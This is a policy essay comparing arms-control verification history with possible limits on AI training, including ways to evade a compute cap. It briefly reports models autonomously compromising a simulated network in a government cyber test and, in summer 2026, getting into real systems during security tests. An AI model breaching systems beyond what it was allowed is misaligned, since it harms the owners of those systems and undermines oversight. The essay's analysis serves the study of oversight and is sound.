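The Soviet decision also makes sense in these terms. Molecular biology promised a higher λ and a bigger prize, and secrecy kept τ low.

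The model fits that history badly in two respects. Coe and Vaynman assume that each state knows every quantity in the model except whether the other is currently arming in secret. In 1971 American officials did not know how much germ weapons were worth to Moscow, and they seem to have assumed that Moscow valued them about as much as Washington did. The model also assumes that a state punishes any cheating it detects, and without that response better detection would not deter cheating. Washington protested for years about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, but the Soviet programme continued.

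### What inspectors add and what they cost

Inspectors raise τ, the chance of catching a cheat early. For the hidden weapon in the table, they would have to raise it from 2 per cent in each period to about 66 per cent. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections had no side effects, some level of inspection would always be enough to sustain a treaty, however big the prize. In that case, military value would not determine which treaties work. With perfect inspection, the rival would discover any cheating immediately. Both states would then be where they would have been without a treaty, and until then they would have saved the cost of the race.

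Any treaty with inspectors faces a transparency-security trade-off. The inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. Sometimes a range of inspections meets both requirements. At other times, the least inspection that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, and no treaty is possible even though both sides would gain from one.

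The naval treaties of the 1920s did not need on-site inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of a new one. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could enlarge its army quickly. The great powers knew that inspectors could deal with this, because Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and even the French admitted that it had worked. But Britain refused to accept inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little Britain's promise to help defend them was worth.

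Iraq shows how the same trade-off can make a state look guilty. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the arms control scholar Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security, and his palaces were big enough to hide a laboratory. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while supporting plots against him. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

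Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq and the United States would have made a deal and avoided the 2003 war. The American government also had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. Coe and Vaynman also credit his son-in-law's defection with exposing Iraq's germ weapons, although inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit making anthrax. But their explanation of why Iraq obstructed inspectors is persuasive, because Iraq had little left to hide.

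Negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States wanted a treaty on land-based intermediate-range missiles to include the right to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would give Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. In the second round of talks they suggested limited inspections and a sensor at the exit of one missile factory, which could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, after deciding that their generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

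Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was partly from what officials said about it. That is risky because an official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can claim that it would expose secrets. The British documents are better evidence than most because ministers were discussing their weakness in private and had no reason to invent it.

### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested whether differences in how hard weapons are to inspect explain which ones states limit. They listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in modern times, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They counted a technology more than once if it changed considerably over time, which gave them 29 episodes.

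They rated each technology on two qualities, neither of which measures how useful it is as a weapon. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. They judged it by the technology's physical features, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which depends partly on its cost. An inspector examining a widely used technology is likely to see other secrets too.

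| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites. States reached treaties with few obstacles. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Many treaties, but states avoided inspections or restricted them. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology, chemicals, biology before 1953. Several treaties, with inspections or a narrow scope. | Biology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970. Almost no treaties. |

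Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Civilian and military work look alike there, so intrusive inspections are necessary, but the technology is so widespread that those inspections are also dangerous.

Long-range missiles are the best evidence that military value does not decide whether an arms treaty works. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing the number of these missiles. The Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both missile and space facilities, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets had become bigger and still took off from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits in 1972.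 Missiles were no less valuable by then, since both governments still regarded them as the core of their defence.

Scholars disagree on what had changed. Vaynman and Volpe stress that civilian and military rockets had come to look different. They point out that by 1962 American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites but could not tell the civilian programme from the military one. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so their effects cannot be separated using the missile case alone.

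The United States and the Soviet Union both saw a danger in anti-satellite weapons, but they failed in three attempts to negotiate a ban between 1978 and 1989. By then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle would never attack a satellite but could not work out how to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems.

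Nuclear technology is perhaps the strongest case against the idea that states only give up what they do not value. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and many countries without the bomb wanted it or might have come to want it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they promised not to acquire it and accepted inspections, though the superpowers put heavy pressure on some of them. Nuclear plants are separate from the rest of industry and the army, so inspectors learned little about anything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also thought the Soviets would have less reason to attack if they could see that West Germany had no bomb.

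Vaynman and Volpe's different treatment of chemicals and biology is the weakest part of their study for comparing the two conventions. They say both kinds of weapon have a narrow role in specialised military units and are related to civilian technologies throughout the economy. Yet they class chemicals among the technologies with few uses, because the weapons had a narrow military role, and biology since 1953 among those with many.

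Vaynman and Volpe may have good reasons for separating biology from chemicals, since modern armed forces also use biotechnology in medicine and defence. Still, another researcher could reasonably have grouped the two together, and the theory would then have fit the cases less well. If chemicals belonged in the dead zone, the chemical convention would have inspectors where the theory predicts none. If biology belonged with chemicals, the theory would predict inspectors for biology too. Vaynman and Volpe count the biological convention as support for their theory, even though states signed it, because it has no working system of checks.

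The study has other limits, which Vaynman and Volpe partly acknowledge. It covers only 29 episodes, and just two fall in the easiest group, both involving the same two superpowers in roughly the same period. Vaynman and Volpe also rated the technologies and judged the outcomes themselves, although they published their rules. They claim only that technology narrows states' choices, not that it determines whether states agree.

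### Treaties with little checking

If low military value made treaties work, the treaties with the least verification should cover the least useful weapons and still hold. Two treaties fit this pattern: the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. No government is publicly known to have broken either. Under the Seabed Treaty, states mostly monitor compliance themselves and can complain to the UN Security Council, much as they do under the Biological Weapons Convention.

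The Antarctic and seabed treaties had other advantages. Anyone who built a missile base in Antarctica would have to ship everything past the scientists of rival countries. Few states could put nuclear weapons on the seabed at all, and those that could already had submarines that did the job better. Neither place had an industry that might serve as cover. The biological convention was similar in that American officials saw little military value in the weapon and the treaty had no inspectors, but it had none of these other advantages.

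Researchers have begun to measure checking more systematically. Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a score out of 100 for the strength of their verification. They did this at a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026. The score combines six things, such as how many methods of checking a treaty has, how far inspectors can go and whether inspections happen automatically. These are some of the scores, rounded:

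| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 59 |
| New START (2010) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 57 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range | 54 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 49 |
| Open Skies (1992) | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | 36 |
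| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological and toxin weapons | 19 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | 17 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 14 |

The agreements at the top of the table cover weapons that governments valued very highly, which would be surprising if value alone made treaties hard. The reason may be that governments insist on checking the weapons they fear. On average, agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher than the others, but there were many exceptions, which Miars and colleagues think politics explains better than danger does. Washington and Moscow could each demand as much from the other as they had to give, while talks among many countries tended to produce weaker checks.

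The scores are rough. The team chose the weights and doubled those for the number of methods and the depth of access. Their online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking shifts. The Antarctic score looks too low, because the treaty gives its main members the right to send observers to any station at any time. The scores also measure only what a treaty provides for, not whether anyone complied with it or for how long. The United States and Russia abandoned the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

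In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight and found that nearly 40 per cent have none. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. A change in the usefulness of weapons is unlikely to explain such a sudden stop. Relations among the great powers are a likelier cause, as is the Bush administration's dislike of binding limits, which also ended the talks on a biological protocol in 2001. The paper's categories are a little loose, since it lists SALT among the achievements of independent inspection although each superpower checked the other with its own satellites.

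### How much checking is enough

The formula shows how much detection a treaty needs only after somebody has decided how valuable the weapon is and how much cheating would matter. Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued for decades that these are political decisions. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), she found that governments agree on checks when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and think workable checks will not cost too much. Opponents of a treaty can raise the verification standard until no system meets it.

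In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives an example from early 1963, when the superpowers were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, not an expert's calculation. The two sides also disagreed about other details, and in the end they banned tests everywhere except underground.

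American governments have used at least three standards of verification. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, describes how officials in the first years of the Cold War wanted nearly foolproof verification. In the 1960s a group of scholars around Harvard and MIT argued for "adequate" verification, which would detect or deter any violation big enough to matter before it did harm. Reagan's officials replaced this with a much stricter standard, "effective" verification.

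On paper, the definition set by Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms negotiator, is nearly the same as "adequate". It requires a system that detects cheating in time to respond, before the cheat gains a strategic advantage (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). But the two groups differed in their beliefs about the Soviet Union. The scholars thought both sides had more than enough nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would change nothing. Reagan's officials thought even minor cheating could give Moscow an advantage. People who agreed on every technical fact could therefore disagree about whether a treaty was verifiable.

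Opponents of arms treaties sometimes used technical doubts to hide other motives. From 1982 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the verification procedures for two treaties on underground nuclear tests. Neither country had ratified the treaties, but both had observed them since 1977. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, conclude that the talks produced useful new procedures but also showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

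The nuclear test ban treaty is an even clearer case. The Senate rejected it in 1999, although the elder President Bush had said seven years earlier that the armed forces did not need to test new warhead designs any more. Senators argued about undetected foreign tests and the reliability of old warheads. But according to Gallagher, some opposed the treaty because a Democratic president had negotiated it, and others because they wanted the United States to remain free to test if it ever changed its mind. The second group could oppose the treaty without thinking that tests had any present use.

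Beliefs about military value also affected the standard of verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1971 U.S. officials thought a procedure for complaints was enough, but in 2001 they thought even visits to facilities were too little, mainly because they had come to take biological weapons seriously.

Evidence does not always correct such beliefs. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, Allan Krass warned that states, like individuals, tend to use evidence to confirm what they already think. He concluded that nobody can say in general how much verification is enough, and that governments have to negotiate the answer each time.

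Gallagher's argument is hard to test, because one can nearly always find somebody who opposed a failed treaty, or say that the important people wanted a successful one. Politics also has less influence where the evidence is good. Nobody in the 1920s could have claimed for long that battleships were impossible to count. In 1963, underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, so even a government that badly wanted a complete test ban would have had to decide how many doubtful tremors it could ignore.

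## Is advanced AI more like chemicals or more like biology?

Advanced AI has more in common with biology than with chemicals. Its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart, it is spreading through armies and economies at once, and a thief who copies one set of files can take a company's most valuable secret. But training the largest models still takes big industrial sites full of scarce equipment, and outsiders can find those sites much more easily than they can find a germ laboratory. Governments also value AI far more than Nixon's advisers valued germ weapons, so in perceived military value it is closer to nerve gas in the 1980s.

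| | Chemicals | Biology | Advanced AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived military value | High in the Pentagon until about 1990 | Low in Washington in 1971, apparently higher in Moscow | High and rising |
| Distinguishability | Low, but a limited number of plants make the main ingredients | Very low, since one room may be enough | A large training site is easy to find, but its purpose is hard to tell |
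| Integration | Wide in the economy, narrow in the armed forces | Wide in the economy, with uses in military medicine and defence | Wide in the economy and spreading through the armed forces |
| Industry | Helped to write the inspection rules | Accepted declarations but resisted visits without an accusation | Divided, with some leading firms asking for shared limits |
| Hedging | Hidden remnants in Libya and Syria | Standby plants and secret laboratories | Large data centres can switch to a banned training run |

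### A technology that governments want

In 1969, National Security Council staff could find no clear military use for lethal germs. Few officials in Washington, Beijing or London are likely to think the same about AI.

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks, that was deliberately built with no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April that year. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the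 quickest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

An army could not count on doing the same to a rival's command network. The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, also noted in September that nobody had yet seen cyberattacks jump to match the record number of security patches software makers were issuing.

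But perceived military value depends on what officials believe, and their beliefs are fairly clear. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the most advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reports similar concerns from China's top intelligence official. After the December result, Britain's cyber agency published a response titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

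The Pentagon is also reorganising around autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. Congress has to authorise the new command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

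The command could matter to a treaty, because a permanent headquarters for autonomous warfare would have the same interest in defending its weapons as the Chemical Warfare Service had in the 1920s. But the command focuses mainly on cheap drones in large numbers, and the software that steers a drone is usually tiny compared with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, so a cap on the largest training runs would not affect most of its work. The command's creation is therefore stronger evidence of resistance to a ban on autonomous weapons than of resistance to a training cap.

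Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States, China and others are spending more and more on AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power.

States sometimes give up weapons they want, so this evidence does not settle the question. The United States gave up nerve gas because it expected to gain more from disarming Iraq than it would lose by disarming itself, and it accepted limits on battleships and long-range missiles while it still valued both. A government deciding whether to limit AI would likewise weigh its own use for the technology against its fear of a rival's AI or of losing control of its own.

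The British test gives rich countries reason for such fear, because they have the most networks to lose. The price of the quickest run also recalls Matthew Meselson's argument that a nuclear power should want strategic weapons to stay too expensive for everyone else. The argument fits AI only partly. Germ weapons were cheap to make as well as to use, while a leading AI model is very expensive to train but cheap to copy and run. That gives the leading countries a strong reason to stop finished models from spreading, but a weaker reason to stop training new ones. A treaty based on this interest alone would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would probably face the objections other governments raised to President Bush's 2 per cent reserve of gas.

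AI's commercial value may be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than its military value. The Chemical Weapons Convention cost the chemical industry very little, because companies could keep selling chlorine and solvents. A cap on AI training would restrict civilian products as well as military ones, because the same model can serve both uses.

### The forecast of failure

Vaynman and Volpe predicted in 2023 that efforts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They expect AI to end up in their dead zone, the category for widely used technologies whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart.

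Vaynman and Volpe argue that a military AI system will probably look like its civilian counterpart, with any sign of its purpose hidden in its code. Inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings to find that sign. Governments would refuse, because armies and companies will use AI in so many other things that even a little information about one system could expose weaknesses elsewhere. They expect this problem to outlast today's uncertainty about what AI can do, and think it would obstruct a deal even between equal powers that both wanted one.

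A bank could use the model from the cyber test to look for holes in its own network, and an inspector who examined the model would find nothing different about it. Missile inspectors could distinguish even similar weapons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, had an identical first stage, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, but a model gives off no such signal of its purpose.

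Companies are also integrating AI into military tools, as Vaynman and Volpe expected. Help Net Security lists three partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies to put advanced models into such tools: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. An inspector at one of those AI companies might now learn about weapons as well as commercial products, and Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments guard military secrets more closely than commercial ones. Chemical inspections rarely raised this problem because gas had such a narrow role in the armed forces.

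"Insurmountable" is still too strong. AI is not among the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied. Their rules excluded anything that only enables or improves weapons, such as electricity or microprocessors, and they extended the theory to AI in their conclusion. They point out that most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone and that no treaty limits any of them. They do not count this as support for the theory, because states had little to gain from such limits in the first place. The absence of treaties on general-purpose technologies therefore cannot show whether information problems would prevent a treaty on AI.

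Their forecast also concerns telling military AI from civilian AI, but a cap on training compute would not require that distinction. It would apply to every large training run whatever its purpose, so inspectors would measure compute without having to judge intent. The biological equivalent would be a limit on the size of all fermenters, including those that make beer, and no government would have agreed to that in 1971. A cap is less absurd for AI because only a handful of companies train the largest models, while breweries and vaccine plants are widespread. It would avoid the hardest question of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would also forbid some harmless work.

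A more general ban looks much less promising. Scharre and Lamberth also think an absolute ban on military uses of AI is probably infeasible, because civilian developers make the technology and it is widely available.

A technology's place in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme can change, as it did when military and civilian rockets began to look different. Military and civilian AI do not seem to be diverging in this way, because defence contractors are adopting civilian companies' models. If the theory is right, a treaty on AI will get harder to reach with each new military contract.

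Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to limit behaviour than capability. An attack on a power grid is easier to observe than the development of the software behind it. However, other states could respond only after the damage was done, a weakness the Geneva Protocol shared.

### What outsiders can see

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, but considered only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips. He asked whether this would be harder to verify than compliance with nuclear treaties.

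In the nuclear record he reviewed, the strongest verification systems for three kinds of treaty (bans on acquiring the bomb, limits on superpower arsenals and bans on nuclear tests) have had no known major failure. Earlier systems were worse. Inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors much stronger powers.

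Baker compared the likely objections to AI inspections with objections that governments had overcome before. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all have revealed the locations of their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. By his rough calculations, AI inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. There are no laws or precedents for AI inspections, but nuclear inspectors also began with only research reactors and later gained access to all of a country's nuclear facilities. He concluded that with the right preparations, the foreseeable problems of checking AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed.

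Daley writes that an outsider might notice a large training run because it needs thousands of chips, along with power, cooling and fast connections between the machines, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. The work also leaves evidence before the model is finished. Growing anthrax, by contrast, may take one room and a few days.

Chips are also easier to account for than microbes, because they do not multiply and each has a maximum speed. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site can do at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who trusts the chip count can rule out a larger run there in that time without seeing any code. UN inspectors in Iraq used similar arithmetic on the country's imports of growth medium.

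That ceiling helps only if the inspector knows about all the chips. Daley distinguishes three ways around a limit. A government can build a secret cluster, which inspectors would have to detect. It can divide one run among several companies or countries, so that each site may look small and inspectors would have to add up the total. Or its researchers can find more efficient methods, so that a run below the limit produces a model the limit was meant to prevent. Inspectors can't fix this last problem, because no one has broken the rules. Daley adds that developers can also get new abilities from an existing model by letting it do more computing when it answers, with no new training run to observe.

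Baker's comparison has its own gaps. His optimism depended on researchers developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data, and he assumed that ordinary consumer chips would not offer a loophole. Nuclear energy sites also stand apart from the rest of the economy, which Vaynman and Volpe give as the main reason states let inspectors in. A government gives away about as much by revealing a data centre's address as by revealing a reactor's, but it gives away much more by letting inspectors inside the data centre, because the same machines may be serving hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency.

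A visible data centre therefore poses the same problem as a fermenter, on a larger scale. A satellite can show the building and perhaps the power it uses, but not whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions. According to Daley, a monitor trying to find out might ask about the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, the network traffic and the training work itself. A rival could learn from the answers how fast the country can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

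Daley expects the problem to reinforce itself. Fear of spying makes a government restrict its data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other side then asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes this worse, because software that is better at spotting a banned run is also better at extracting secrets from the same records. Daley's argument is persuasive as a warning, but no case supports it yet, and the superpowers escaped a similar loop over missiles in the 1980s.

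The agreement Daley has in mind is also weaker than a cap. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could still carry them out. He assumes both would value the warning. A country that expected a lasting monopoly from a small lead would have no reason to join.

Inspectors need to act faster with AI than they did with gas. If they find an illegal stock of shells, they can watch workers destroy it. But the owner of a finished model can copy its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, to another country before an inspector arrives. So AI is more like chemicals during training, when inspectors can find the facility and count the equipment. After training, it is more like biology, because anyone with a copy of the weights can make more, as with a vial of bacteria.

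### What the companies want

In late November 2026 two of the leading American AI companies said publicly that AI development needed limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for limits across the industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that, according to Altman and Brockman, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender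 humanity's control over its future, and every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

In their proposal, Altman and Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Unlike Nixon's advisers, they want limits on a technology that they think is extremely useful.

On the same day, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of its most advanced new models until its filters against misuse improved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Like Nixon in 1969, Amodei acted without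 waiting for anyone else, but Anthropic will go ahead with the model it delayed, while Nixon gave up a weapon he did not expect to need.

The industry has meanwhile fought many legal limits at home. In 2025 large technology companies lobbied Congress to bar American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the idea, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That August, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI laws and Brockman as one of its main backers. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. A company can consistently want one set of national or worldwide rules and object to fifty different ones. Still, a senator reading Brockman's call for shared limits might reasonably ask why he had also helped fund a campaign against regulation.

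The chemical companies of the 1980s are an obvious model for what OpenAI is now asking, because they too preferred rules that bound their competitors as well. A limit binding on every leading laboratory would similarly protect OpenAI from losing ground to a less careful rival.

However, the chemical companies had stopped making the weapons they wanted to ban, whereas AI companies would be limiting their next product. The dye makers of the 1920s, who appealed to national defence to protect their tariffs, are a closer parallel. OpenAI made a similar appeal in March 2025, when it cited competition with China in asking the White House for relief from state laws.

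AI companies seem more like drug makers in how easily their secrets could be stolen. Drug makers feared the theft of a few cells, and anyone who copies an AI model's weights can run the model without repeating the training. This risk would be a serious problem if inspectors had to examine the model itself, but a smaller one if they only counted chips.

AI companies have so far been more open than the drug makers were in one respect. A British government institute ran cyber tests on OpenAI's models with their safeguards disabled and published the results. This was somewhat like the trial inspections that chemical companies hosted before the chemical weapons treaty. But testing a finished model reveals little about how the company trained it, so these tests are weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

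The chemical industry was also largely united in support of the treaty, which weakened the opposition in the Senate. Opponents of an AI treaty would find plenty of companies to testify for them, and other firms, including chip makers and data centre owners, could lose sales under a cap.

Public anger might change the companies' position, as it changed the chemical industry's after Vietnam. In the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys. These incidents embarrassed the companies, but they were far less serious than Bhopal, and it is hard to tell how much they influenced the November proposals.

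### Preparing for the other side to cheat

The Soviet Union had to build special standby plants to be ready to make germ weapons in a war. A government hedging against an AI treaty might not have to build anything, because a data centre that runs AI models for customers can often use the same chips for training. Its owner can switch between the two without changing the building, which would leave outsiders little time to notice.

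A hedging government could also buy chips early. They are legal and useful, and they do not die in storage as germs do, although they lose value as newer chips appear. A treaty might require each country to declare its existing chips, as the chemical convention did with shells. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but smugglers have brought some in, so China would have to either reveal those chips or breach the treaty from the start. The United States would have a different reason to hold back, because a complete list of its data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them.

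Defence would be at least as good an excuse for AI as it was for the secret American germ projects. After the cyber test in December, a government could plausibly say that it needs the strongest attacking model it can build to find the holes in its own networks. The claim might well be true, but a rival that learned of such a model would have no good way to check.

Each government may also hedge because it expects the other to. Officials in Washington and Beijing could justify secret training runs as the KGB justified the Soviet germ programme, by claiming that the other side had never stopped. A treaty would add a new reason to start such runs, because a secret run is worth more when the rival has stopped.

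In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible despite a large gain from cheating if the other side is likely to notice early enough. Cheating on AI offers a much larger gain than cheating on germ weapons did, but it is probably easier to detect, at least while training runs stay large. Nobody knows either quantity well enough to say whether the easier detection outweighs the larger gain. If better training methods keep shrinking the run needed to cheat, the chance of detection will fall while the gain stays the same.

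### What governments have said

The American, Chinese and British governments all spoke in autumn 2026 about keeping AI under control, but they put very little in writing. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

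Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. Even after the Americans and Soviets submitted identical drafts of the biological convention in 1971, one side broke it.

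Britain has offered the most detailed plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The biological convention has no independent checks, but Burnham has not yet said who would carry out the compact's checks or whether the compact would be binding.

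Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed in November to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text. The governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding, and the United States had proposed a nonbinding agreement.

The promises of human control mostly cover how people use AI and who makes the decisions. A government could keep all of them and still train models of any size, just as a member of the Geneva Protocol could stockpile poison gas. None of the public accounts of these talks mentions a limit on training.

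## How could limits on AI development be designed in the light of this record?

Governments have not proposed a limit on AI training, but researchers have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing models.

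Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign. They also accept that the United States would lose its lead and that the treaty would put sensitive information at risk. Their draft is still worth studying for readers who do not share their fears, because it answers most of the questions diplomats faced over biological and chemical weapons, usually with a number or a deadline. Other researchers have gone further on one of those questions, how to verify compliance.

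### What to limit

The biological and chemical conventions ban activities based on their purpose. Most AI proposals limit training compute instead. The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval in advance, and smaller runs need no approval. The draft also caps further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10²³ operations.

These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. People could keep using many of these models, because their developers have published the weights and nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 naval treaty, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

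Treaty designers would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained. Inspectors can measure training compute instead, though the same amount of compute produces a more capable model as training methods improve.

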